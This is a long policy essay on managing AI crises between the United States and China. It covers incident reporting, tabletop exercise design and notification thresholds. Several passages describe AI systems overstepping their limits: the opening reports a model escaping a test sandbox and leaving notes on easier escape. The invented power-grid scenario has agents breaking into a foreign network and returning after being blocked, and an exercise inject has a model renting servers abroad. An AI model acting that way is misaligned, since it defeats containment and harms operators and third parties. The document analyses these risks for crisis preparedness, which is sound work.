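The Hugging Face breach is also the best evidence that a laboratory can lose control of its models. OpenAI had removed many of the models' usual safeguards to test their hacking skills, and relied on the sandbox to contain them. Rogoff writes in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* that one model reportedly left notes on how future systems could get out more easily. The breach only partly supports the more severe scenarios, because OpenAI contained the problem once it knew about it. It is still conjecture that a model could keep running after its developers had tried everything to stop it.

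From abroad, a severe loss of control of an AI system might look like a military emergency. A company would suddenly take data centres offline, officials would arrive at its offices, and the government would refuse to comment. Analysts in the rival country would have to guess whether a test had gone wrong or a secret project had succeeded. Rogoff compares the OpenAI breach to the unproven theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The comparison is also a warning for crisis planners, because the United States and China have argued about the virus's origin for years without agreeing on the basic facts.

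A government has one practical reason to tell its rival about this type of crisis. If copies of the model have reached servers in the rival's territory, only the rival can shut them down. The rival will need to know what to look for, and the developer may be the only one who can tell it.

### Military accidents and false alarms

When a crewless vessel hits a warship or a drone fires without orders, there is no one on board to question. The state that sent it may have lost contact before the accident, so it might not know what happened when first asked.

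An American start-up backed by the US Navy has already sent autonomous vessels to watch Chinese boats suspected of illegal fishing, according to OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Autonomous Vessels to Track Chinese Ghost Fleets* (2026), which reports no harm. A collision there would involve foreign civilians, and Beijing would have little reason to distinguish the company from the navy.

The nearest precedent for a mistaken firing did not involve AI. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter jet after mistaking it for a missile from the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group in Yemen. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier group learned of the mistake partly from a radio call saying "Stop shooting at us." That call was possible because the pilots and the ship were on the same side, but the crew of a Chinese aircraft would probably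 have no radio link to the people operating an American drone.

Private companies can make military crises harder to interpret even when their AI works well. During the war with Iran in 2026, Chinese firms used AI to analyse satellite images and other data, and published details of American troop and equipment movements. The United States asked for the distribution of satellite images to stop, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026). The firms may have been seeking publicity and customers, but American commanders could reasonably have wondered whether Beijing was helping Iran.

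The most serious known case of an AI error between the United States and China occurred in spring 2026, when an intelligence report wrongly warned American forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which Ynetnews summarises in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified it. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials checked the report and found the error.

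If the operation had gone ahead, Beijing would have seen American troops seize a Chinese ship on a false charge. It would probably have assumed that Washington had invented the evidence, and an explanation that blamed a chatbot would have sounded like a poor excuse.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, contrasts this episode with the technology industry's "imaginary" doomsdays about rogue AI. The contrast is too sharp, since the break-ins by AI agents were also real, but Biddle is right that the chatbot misled people who were supervising it directly. A rule that humans must approve military action helps only if they check what the AI has told them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who attended the unofficial talks in Thailand, said of a separate American targeting error that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence (The Decoder, *The US military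 used AI to pick thousands of targets*).

In nuclear warning there may be no time for such a check. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet system called Oko reported incoming American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more missiles. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses the episode to show the danger of relying on immature systems, but acknowledges that AI could also give leaders more time by detecting an attack sooner. However, there have been very few nuclear crises, so developers have little data to train such systems. Governments also fear that a system will miss a real attack, and this may push them to automate more.

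A false alarm is most dangerous during a standoff. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system produces one false alarm every ten years and detects 99% of real attacks. If leaders think the chance of an attack in a normal year is 1 in 1,000, they should conclude that an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If they are in a standoff and think there is a 10% chance of an attack that week, they should conclude that the same alarm has about a 98% chance of being real. The system is equally reliable in both cases, but Petrov would have found it much harder to judge his alarm false during a standoff.

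*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that existing AI could also worsen leaders' judgement. It could overwhelm them with information, speed up escalation and reinforce their blind spots. The argument applies to AI used anywhere near a nuclear decision, so keeping it out of the launch system would not be enough.

### Terrorists, fabrications and the fear of losing

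A small group that used AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid might leave very little evidence of its identity, but it might leave traces of the AI model it used. Rogoff expects terrorists to try freely available models for biological weapons eventually, and notes that Chinese companies have been especially willing to release theirs. If such a group attacked an American city with the help of a Chinese model, some officials in Washington would suspect the Chinese government, even though anyone could have downloaded the model.

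The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a standard formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. AI may increase all three, since it can help attackers, add weak points to complex systems and shorten the time available to respond. The increases multiply, so if each factor rose by half, the risk would more than triple (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4). The formula is better for explaining how dangers combine than for measuring them, because nobody has reliable numbers to put into it.

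People can fabricate an incident without access to weapons or networks. Rappler fact-checked a YouTube video claiming that Chinese warships had fired warning shots at two American ships near the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The video cited a CNN report that did not exist, and had about 15,000 views. It may not have been made with AI, and it caused no crisis. The US Navy could disprove such a claim by asking the two ships' crews. A fake recording of a president giving a secret order would be harder to disprove, because people would expect the president to deny it whether or not it was real. Once fakes are common, a government can also dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated.

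A crisis driven by fear of a decisive lead differs from the other types because there may be no accident to explain, and the rival may really be trying to win. US President Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Channel 4 News. A Chinese planner who takes this literally has a reason to act before the race is over.

Hastings-Woodhouse, who interviewed experts about how the US government might run a central project to build AGI, advises the project to prepare for military threats, sabotage, the theft of its models and a rival's success. It should also plan how to use a decisive advantage without violence or threats to other countries' sovereignty, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, who admits that this may be impossible and in that case would prefer diplomacy to winning.

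This scenario is conjecture, but fear of it could do harm even if no state ever gained such a lead. Su and colleagues warn that a nuclear state that feels it is falling behind might adopt a policy of launching its missiles as soon as it detects an attack. A false alarm would then be much more dangerous. Reassuring a rival is hardest in this scenario, because the rival would want to know what the other state's most secret systems can do.

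### An invented example: a power failure in state B

The states, companies and events in this example are invented. States A and B are nuclear-armed rivals in the third week of a dispute over a strait. A company in A is training AI agents to answer questions from public data. One question is about electricity demand in a port city in B. The regional power operator's website blocks access to detailed figures, and the agents find a way into the operator's internal network.

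| Hour | What happens | What A's leaders believe | What B's leaders believe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agents enter the network | Nothing unusual is happening | Nothing unusual is happening |
| 3 | The agents' requests overload a server and control-room screens freeze. As a precaution, the operator cuts power to 300,000 homes and a naval base | Nothing unusual is happening | The city has an ordinary power cut |
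| 5 | The operator finds the intruders and blocks them. They return by another route | Nothing unusual is happening | Somebody is attacking the grid through servers in A and in a third country, C |
| 7 | A's navy starts an exercise that it scheduled months ago | The exercise is going to plan | A cut power to the base to prepare for a naval operation |
| 9 | B's foreign minister publicly tells A to stop the attack | B is inventing a pretext | A now knows that it must stop |
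| 10 | An engineer at the company, who has not heard the warning, notices odd traffic and halts the agents | B is inventing a pretext | The attack stopped after the warning, so A's government controls it |
| 12 | B puts its coastal missiles on alert | B is about to attack the exercise | The missiles will deter A |
| 15 | The company works out what its agents did and tells A's cyber agency | B is about to attack the exercise | A is planning its next move |
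| 18 | The agency's report reaches A's leaders. B's military gets approval to disable part of A's grid at hour 24 | A company caused the power cut by accident | A must pay a price |
| 20 | A's leader calls B's leader to explain | B should be relieved | A is making excuses |

Most of B's conclusions are wrong but understandable. The power cut hit a naval base, A's ships moved a few hours later, and the intrusion ended soon after a public warning. Together, these coincidences look like a coordinated operation. A's leaders also misread B because they saw the missile alert without knowing about the intrusion that had caused it.

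The most harmful delay was inside A. The company knew at hour 10 that its agents were doing something wrong, but A's leaders didn't find out until hour 18, six hours after B had put its missiles on alert. If the company had called early, even just to say that its agents might have entered a foreign network, A's leaders could have known before the alert. Eight hours is still very short compared with the Australian case, in which the equivalent delay was more than a month.

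If A's leaders say nothing at hour 18, B's strike would go ahead at hour 24. They might still be tempted to stay silent, since the intrusion has stopped and the truth is embarrassing. If they call B, they will need details that B can check. The company has the original question, the agents' logs and a record of why the engineer halted them. The navy can show when it scheduled the exercise. The agents may also have entered systems in A, which would be hard to explain as part of an attack on B. Officials in C may have independent records from the rented servers.

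### Planning by capability

The real crisis will differ from the example. It might start in a hospital, or the company might be unable to halt its agents. Planning for specific scenarios has failed before. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a disease that, like Covid-19, people could spread without symptoms. The choice of scenarios can also distort a plan. Of the 15 national scenarios that the United States used to decide which capabilities it needed, 12 were about terrorism.

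Mengesha and colleagues, who give both examples, propose starting from what a government must be able to do. Their August 2026 paper still uses scenarios, but as varied tests rather than forecasts. It covers four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. For each class, the team picked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the outcome and whether the AI acted without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for a severe scenario to fit each combination. The library has 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers).

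The paper defines a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. The team listed 65 of these. To rate one against a scenario, they first ask three yes-or-no questions:

- **Applicable:** Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- **Deployable:** Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **Necessary:** Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute?

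For each crisis scenario, raters judge whether a capability applies, then score its effectiveness (E) and its harmful side effects (X) from 1 to 3. A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it applies, E is at least 2 and X is at most 2. A stricter rule requires an E of 3, which means the capability could stop the crisis.

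In the power-grid example, A's ability to make a company halt its agents is clearly applicable at hour 5, and effective, because the agents return after the operator blocks them. Its side effects would be small. But A could hardly improvise it, because its officials would need to know which company to call, have a number that somebody answers at night, and have the legal power to give the order.

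The pilot's results suggest that this problem is worse in two of the four classes. The gap between what scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Governments already have health and cyber agencies that can handle part of the response to biological attacks and cyberattacks.

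Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. A government that is nearly ready may therefore still fail. If each of 12 capabilities independently had a 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time.

Coordination, the ability to bring the right institutions together, ranked high under most rules but not under the strict one. It was useful in many scenarios but decisive in only 4% of them, while containing a deployed system was decisive in 32%. Coordination won't stop a runaway system, but it is a sensible place to start because it takes few resources and is widely useful.

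The pilot was small, so these figures are only illustrative. The method also doesn't tell a government when to invest in a capability.

The gap is bigger for crises between rivals. The four classes leave out military accidents, false nuclear warnings and fabrications. One scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", comes close to the fear that one side will gain a decisive lead, but none of the rated capabilities was indispensable in it. The team suggests that its list may be incomplete or that an emergency response cannot solve this kind of problem. The second explanation is plausible, since a government cannot contain or shut down a rival's success.

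The ratings also have no separate score for how a rival would interpret an action. Cutting off servers in another country might score well for containment but look like an attack to their owners. Capability planning is therefore better for deciding what a government should prepare at home, such as a lead agency and the power to halt a company's agents. Scenarios are better for finding misreadings, which depend on the order of events and on what else is happening that week. Diplomats can see from the power-grid example why a halt at hour 10 looked like proof of guilt, which a list of capabilities would not show.

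## How a crisis exercise is built and run

Organisers can look for misreadings in advance by running a tabletop exercise, in which participants play decision-makers and talk through an unfolding crisis. According to Borchers et al. (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, the organisers give small groups the same prompts, and each group works out its own response under time pressure. Diplomats and lawyers can take part as well as engineers, because nobody has to attack or defend a working computer network.

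### Purpose and scenario

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes between wargames that train the players and wargames that try to answer a question. Organisers of a crisis exercise need to choose between these purposes before they write anything. To train officials, they may steer the players into a mistake and then discuss it, but that mistake is not evidence of what the players would have done on their own.

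An exercise works better when it is built around a narrow question, such as whether two governments could exchange a useful warning within an hour when neither knows what caused the crisis. It can't settle a broad question like whether AI makes war more likely. The research organisation RAND has a more exploratory aim for its game Breakwater, described in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). RAND wants to learn when the United States or China might attack the other's AI programme to slow it down, and how beliefs about the pace of AI progress affect the risks each would take. It presents its early results as observations and hypotheses, which is about as much as a new game can support.

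Designers can vary a scenario using the yes-or-no questions from Mengesha and colleagues, such as whether someone intended the outcome. An organiser could keep the visible damage the same and change one answer, so that one group of players faces an attack ordered by a ministry and another faces the same attack by runaway AI agents. If both groups reached the same conclusion, the organisers would know that the players could not use their procedures to tell an accident from an attack.

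Players also have to accept the scenario, or they will spend their time arguing about it. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, urged participants in one workshop not to "fight the scenario". Organisers should still record objections, because an engineer who insists that a model could not behave as described may be right.

### Teams and company roles

When each team plays one government, its members tend to share assumptions, so they can misread the other side as a real government might. In a mixed team, a Chinese player can explain what a Chinese statement means before the Americans act on it. Mixed teams are therefore better for drafting procedures but worse for discovering why they are necessary. An exercise can use national teams during the crisis, then mixed groups to repair what went wrong.

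AI companies need their own team, because they are likely to have the facts first. One company team may not be enough. The Future Society points out that contracts typically prevent a model's developer and the businesses that use it from seeing each other's data, so neither can trace the fault after an accident. Organisers can reproduce this by giving the model's logs to one team and the record of damage to another. Ideally, engineers would play both teams. If former diplomats play them, the organisers have to script the technical answers, so the players learn only what the organisers already believed.

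The organisers themselves usually play everyone else, including journalists, allies and the owners of foreign data centres.

### Injects and moves

An inject is new information that the organisers give to the players. In the invented exercise below, a company in state A has lost control of a model, and copies of it are running on rented servers in state B, a rival.

| Real time | Scenario time | Inject | Move |
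| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9:30 | Hour 0 | The company learns that a test model has rented servers in B | Private: the company decides whether to call A's government |
| 10:00 | Hour 6 | A port in B finds an unknown program in its cargo system and closes | Private: B decides whom to ask and whether to alert its armed forces |
| 10:30 | Hour 9 | A's officials see news of the closed port, and get whatever the company has chosen to tell them | Private: A decides whether to contact B, and writes the exact words |
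| 11:00 | Hour 10 | B receives A's message, or nothing | Joint: two envoys from each side talk for 15 minutes |
| 11:30 | Hour 14 | The company finds twice as many copies as it first reported. B sees a fake video of A's defence minister taking credit | Private: each team decides whether it still believes the other |
| 12:00 | Hour 18 | B's engineers can wipe the servers, but this would destroy the evidence | Joint: the teams agree who does what, and in which order |

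In a private move, a team deliberates alone and gives its decision to the organisers. In a joint move, the teams talk to each other. Misunderstandings grow during the private moves, and the joint moves test whether the teams can clear them up. The organisers should deliver each message word for word, because a summary would remove the ambiguity they are looking for.

The inject at 10:30 depends on what the company decided an hour earlier, so the organisers need at least two versions of it. A fixed script is easier to run and lets the organisers compare groups, since every group faces the same events. But with a fixed script the players' choices have no consequences, so the organisers can't test whether a better decision would have helped.

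### Debriefing and readout

Organisers use the debriefing to find out what the players believed. Before revealing the truth, they should ask each team to write down what it thought caused the event, what it thought the other team wanted and what information it most needed. If the organisers wait until afterwards, some players will misremember their guesses as correct.

The organisers then compare the teams' accounts hour by hour and stop wherever they differ. In the example, B may have thought at hour 10 that A's message was a threat. The participants would then discuss what A could have sent instead that B would have believed, and who could have sent it. A good debriefing ends with a list of fixes and a named person to attempt each one.

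Players are more willing to admit mistakes if the published account, or readout, does not name them. At an expert session held in London under the Chatham House Rule in December 2025, The Future Society transcribed the discussion, removed the names and analysed the text with the help of software. It then published ideas that had notable support, and made clear that they were not a consensus. That caveat matters even more between rivals, because a foreign ministry might otherwise mistake one delegate's suggestion for a national position. A full transcript would also be riskier between rivals, since a reader could sometimes identify a speaker from what was said. Instead, two note-takers, one from each side, could agree on a short text before anyone leaves.

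### When real rivals are in the room

The richest public evidence on exercises between Americans and Chinese comes from a project that was not mainly about AI. For more than 15 years, Iain Johnston of Harvard University and Michael Swaine, now at the Quincy Institute think tank in Washington, ran crisis simulations with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual based largely on this work, names the US Defense Intelligence Agency and US Pacific Command as the funders. The Chinese partner was a Beijing foundation with ties to the armed forces.

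In War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine describes a simulation from the 2010s in which China and the Philippines were in a dispute at sea. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to reassure Beijing. This alarmed the Chinese team, which thought the carrier was now ideally placed to attack and harder to hit. An American playing the Chinese side might well have found the move reassuring.

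Over the years, Chinese players also misread American actions as more coordinated than they were. They treated the movement of forces as the most credible signal and gave less weight to what diplomats told them. American players dismissed Chinese warnings and ultimatums as "cheap talk", according to War on the Rocks' *How to Stop the United States and China from Sliding into War* (2024). The two sides also disagreed about which channels were authoritative. If officials behaved similarly in an AI crisis while warships were moving nearby, they would give little weight to a phone call explaining that runaway agents had caused a power cut.

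The manual adds that both sides underestimated how long the other government needed to agree on a position, and read too much into its silence. Organisers of an AI exercise could easily recreate this by holding back a reply for half an hour and asking the waiting team what it thought the silence meant. The Chinese also tended to ask who was to blame, while the Americans concentrated on the immediate problem. After an AI accident, American officials might therefore offer technical help when their Chinese counterparts were waiting for an admission of responsibility.

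Organisers have to decide whether participants should play their own state. American and Chinese officials did in two cyber exercises in 2011, one in Beijing and one in Washington, run jointly by an American and a Chinese think tank. The officials only observed at first but later joined in. Mail & Guardian's *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012) reports that in the first exercise each side described how it would respond to a sophisticated virus like Stuxnet, which had disabled centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In the second, each side knew that the attack had come from the other. James Lewis, the American organiser, said the first game went well and the second "not so well".

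This is one organiser's opinion, and two games are very little evidence, but it suggests that a first exercise on AI should leave the source of the incident unknown so that the teams begin with a shared problem. It also gives some reason to doubt that quick attribution will calm a crisis, because everybody knew who had attacked in the less successful game.

Players give the other side the most information when they represent their own state. This is also a drawback, because serving officers can't reveal real war plans and may bluff about what China or the United States would tolerate, knowing the other side will study what they say. Swapping roles is safer. If Chinese players act as the White House, nobody learns how Washington would respond, but the Americans learn what the Chinese expect of them. Players could also represent invented countries, though most would soon guess which one was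 meant to be China.

Even with these arrangements, engineers have to protect their employers' secrets, and officials have to protect classified information. Invented systems help, because an officer can discuss how a fictional warning network fails without describing a real one. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), who both took part in the long-running US-China nuclear dialogue, write in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* that participants spoke in a private capacity but all still had to "stay within certain parameters". The two found tabletop exercises and small groups especially useful for getting Chinese participants to speak more freely.

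In the same dialogue, the two sides needed about four or five years just to reach a common understanding of basic terms such as "deterrence", which suggested blackmail to Chinese listeners. Organisers of AI exercises could save time by starting with the glossaries that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have written.

### The exercises on AI so far

Most published exercises on AI crises have been American events in which non-Chinese participants played China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one that the institute held in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium. Participants took roles such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. After a briefing on AI risks, they received ambiguous intelligence that a leading laboratory might have lost control of a system. Later updates added signs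 of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI.

The players had to judge whether the intelligence was reliable, how to contain the system and what response would be proportionate. IST concluded that current crisis procedures may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. One attendee, Peter Huang, said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". The scenario was a good test of coordination within Washington but could reveal much less about Beijing. With so many injects in one session, it is also hard to know which caused the difficulty.

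Two days later IST brought together more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and civil society representatives in Washington for a workshop on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This was a structured discussion with no injects or opposing moves. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* sets out four possible worlds in about 2030, which differ in how far states have built AI into NC3 and in how well international rules work:

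- In the "AI Stability Zone", states use AI widely under strong rules.
- In the "AI Arms Race", they use it widely without any.
- In "Human Controlled Stability", they keep it out of critical functions.
- In "Asymmetric Instability", the United States and China are cautious while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea are not.

Groups worked backwards from each world to the eight to ten decisions or events that would have produced it. They then considered how that world would affect attack warnings, updates to target lists and advice to commanders. Even the stable worlds have weaknesses. In the first, governments agreed on rules only after AI errors had nearly led to nuclear use over Ukraine and Taiwan, and some strategists doubt that human oversight would survive the time pressure of a crisis.

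Because the scenarios were hypothetical, the participants could talk without revealing classified information. The method is good for choosing which dangers later exercises should cover. It is less useful for finding out whether a warning would reach the right person, since nobody had to send one. The materials mention no Chinese or Russian participants. A Russian expert might well have objected to the fourth world, in which Russia is one of the reckless powers.

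The London session in December 2025 was part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law. It brought together 36 experts from 12 countries, including people from AI companies, national AI safety institutes and the OECD. They discussed incidents for several hours but did not simulate one. The Future Society reports that many organisations have response plans they have never tested. Staff may have forgotten their training, and new AI capabilities may have made the plans obsolete. Aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, require regular drills. The group recommends that regulators hold tabletop exercises with companies and other organisations, and that companies run their own drills.

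The Hoover Institution at Stanford University ran a more conventional wargame in Washington in autumn 2025. Joshua Keating, a journalist who took part, describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). A bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission during a standoff over Taiwan. A naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the fleet's defences. The system had been 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat.

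Keating's team agreed, on the condition that a human approve any shot. A few days later the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed several of its crew, which brought the two countries to the brink of war. All the groups that played the game required human approval, and they kept that requirement however dangerous the crisis became.

The result is encouraging but limited. Americans were guessing what Chinese commanders would do, so the result is better evidence of how American experts on China think than of how China would act. The misfire also seems to have been scripted. If so, no choice of settings could have prevented it, and the game can't show whether human approval would stop such an accident.

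RAND ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, with former US federal officials among the players. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, first with propaganda and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. In a Taiwan game in July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives faced simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

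| Exercise | Format | Chinese or Russian participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US-China cyber games, 2011 | Each side described its own response | Chinese officials |
| Swaine and Johnston's project, over 15 years | Crisis simulations, mostly about military disputes | Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers |
| IST, 8 April 2025 | Role-play of a laboratory's loss of control | None named. Participants played China |
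| IST, 10 April 2025 | Discussion of AI in nuclear systems | None named |
| Hoover Institution, autumn 2025 | Wargame about Taiwan | None named. American staffers and China specialists played Chinese commanders |
| Athens Roundtable, 4 December 2025 | Discussion without a simulation | Nationalities not listed |
| RAND, 2025–26 | Seven role-playing games | None named. China was a simulated opponent |

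No organiser mentions a Russian player. Chinese experts have worked through AI scenarios in the Brookings-Tsinghua and China-Europe dialogues, but their organisers have published little about how the sessions ran. The exercises with the most detailed public accounts are therefore mostly not outsiders' best sources of information about Chinese reactions.

### What an exercise can reveal

Exercises are best at finding practical faults. A team that decides to warn the other government may discover that nobody in the room knows which office to call. The Australian government could have learned this from an exercise before the Medicare breach. In RAND's games, players found that state and local officials might be the first to face an attack and might lack clear communication with federal agencies.

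Players may also discover that they use the same words differently, as the Chinese and American experts did with "loss of control". Players who have acted on the wrong meaning are more likely to remember the difference than those who have only read about it in a glossary.

An exercise can easily test a deadline by timing each step. Suppose two governments want to promise to notify each other within an hour of a company detecting a serious incident. In the exercise, the company needs 20 minutes to confirm that something is wrong, 15 to get a lawyer's approval and 10 to reach the right official. The government then takes 30 minutes to agree on the wording. The total is 75 minutes, even with everyone awake and in the same building. The governments would need either a longer deadline or a first message that somebody could send without full approval.

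An exercise can reveal real faults, such as a telephone number that doesn't work, even if the scenario is unlikely or the players behave unrealistically.

### What an exercise cannot reveal

Organisers cannot use an exercise to estimate how likely a crisis is, because they begin with the crisis already under way. The chance of war in a given year is roughly the chance of a crisis multiplied by the chance that the crisis leads to war, so they cannot estimate that from an exercise alone either.

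A single game is weak evidence of how often similar groups would escalate to war. Suppose that 30% would do so in a particular scenario. One run would still end peacefully 70% of the time, and three runs would all end peacefully about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Repeating the game gives a better estimate. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming, devised a nuclear crisis game in 2018 that former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers have played 115 times, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. With that many independent runs, an analyst could estimate a 30% rate to within about 8 percentage points. The estimate would apply only to those players in that scenario, and real leaders might behave differently.

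A controlled study would change one feature at a time, assign players at random and run each version often enough to rule out chance. It could show, for example, whether a hotline made players less likely to escalate. Comparing two groups once provides much weaker evidence. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) made such a comparison, with humans and an AI each playing the US National Security Council. The humans declined to defend two small islands by force, but escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and called an attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down in the humans' game but invaded Taiwan in the AI's, where the American side was more cautious.

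The institute attributes the different endings to the humans' early aggressiveness. That may be right, but chance or the Chinese side's behaviour could also explain the difference. This game is too little evidence to conclude that escorting ships through a blockade makes China retreat.

AI players could make exercises much cheaper to repeat. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading language models played opponents in simulated nuclear crises, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Payne sees some human patterns in the models' reasoning, including wishful thinking, and believes such simulations could become a powerful tool once researchers know where models do and don't imitate people. Panda and Reddie object that games between language models provide data about language models, not about human behaviour. League and Dawson also used AI players in *Where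 Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), and say in the subtitle that they don't know the answer.

For now, Panda and Reddie's objection is decisive against using AI players to predict what a president would do. AI players could still help organisers find gaps in a scenario before people play it.

Even in a perfectly controlled study, participants would know that nobody will die. Real leaders would be tired, afraid and under pressure from their own armed forces and public, perhaps for days. Every group in the Hoover game insisted on human approval, but the players were in no danger. A commander who expected missiles to hit the fleet within seconds might decide differently, and no exercise can safely reproduce that fear.

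## Deciding which incidents to report to other states

An emergency line between two governments is of little use until they agree on which incidents to report. If Washington reports only disasters while Beijing expects to hear about every serious malfunction, Beijing may mistake Washington's silence for concealment. A notification threshold is the agreed level of seriousness at which a state reports an incident to others. Once a threshold is set, a government that hears nothing can conclude that its rival either knows of no incident above it or is breaking the agreement.

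### Too many reports or too few

If the threshold for reporting is low, important reports can get lost among trivial ones. Suppose a country's companies record 1,000 AI incidents a year, of which 10 could alarm a rival. If the government reports 400 incidents, including all 10, its rival gets more than one report a day and only one in 40 matters. The official who reads them could easily miss an important one. So many reports would also expose secrets. One description of a failed safeguard may be harmless, but 400 would show a rival's analysts which models the country is testing and how to get around those models' safeguards.

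With a high threshold, a government might report eight incidents, five of them alarming. Its rival would read all eight reports in full but wouldn't learn about five other alarming incidents. If the threshold is a certain amount of harm, reports also come late, because the harm has to occur and be confirmed first.

Governments that choose their own thresholds for reporting incidents will probably set them too high. The state that sends a report suffers embarrassment and gives up secret information, while its rival gets much of the benefit. Each state might disclose more if it could count on the other to do the same, which is a reason to negotiate a common threshold.

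*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways other fields have eased this trade-off. Under the nuclear convention that followed Chernobyl, states must report any accident whose radiation could cross a border, even if its effects at home are mild. A separate seven-level severity scale, introduced four years later, is used to inform the public. Under the International Health Regulations, officials ask whether an outbreak is serious, is unusual, could spread internationally or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. Governments must always report four diseases, including smallpox and SARS.

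The health rules do not require officials to confirm the cause first. Rules for AI incidents need the same allowance.

### The proposed criteria

In April 2026 Gomez and colleagues proposed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor starts with what a developer or an incident database has detected and works through the criteria in order to reach one of three outcomes. "Discard" means no international action, "alert" means sharing a warning or offering help, and "escalate" means mobilising a joint response.

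| Criterion | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor? | Discard if it clearly did not. If confidence is low, keep the case open and investigate |
| 2. Scope | Does the incident belong to an excluded field, such as defence? | The written rule excludes no field, so continue |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have the weights of a dangerous model got out, with no confirmed containment? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or stop a system? | Escalate on any yes, even if there is no confirmed harm |
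| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess the combined harm |
| 5. Harm | Has harm in any of ten categories reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? | Escalate if yes |
| 6. Spread | Is there confirmed harm in two or more countries, or is harm still spreading across borders? | Escalate if two countries have confirmed harm, if containment needs action abroad, or if the spreading harm is irreversible. Otherwise, alert if it is spreading across borders |
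| 7. Permanent damage | Will irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate if yes |
| 8. Near miss | Did somebody narrowly avert harm at level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? | Alert if both are true, otherwise discard |

The immediate triggers are the most useful part for crisis preparation. A developer can see that a model's weights have left its servers, but it can't see what the thief does with them. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report such a theft only if it leads to death or injury, so the report might come long after anyone could have prevented the harm.

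To find patterns, the assessor checks about the past 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same model. The search goes back about 60 days for incidents involving similar uses or groups of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models, because these links take longer to notice.

For criterion 7, the assessor estimates D, the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. The assessor does this for each of four kinds of recovery: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring the wider society. A company might stop a leaked model's attacks (D near 0) but never regain control of the copies (D = 1). The assessor would then also set D to 1 for the technical and social damage, on the reasoning that nobody can restore a system they don't control.

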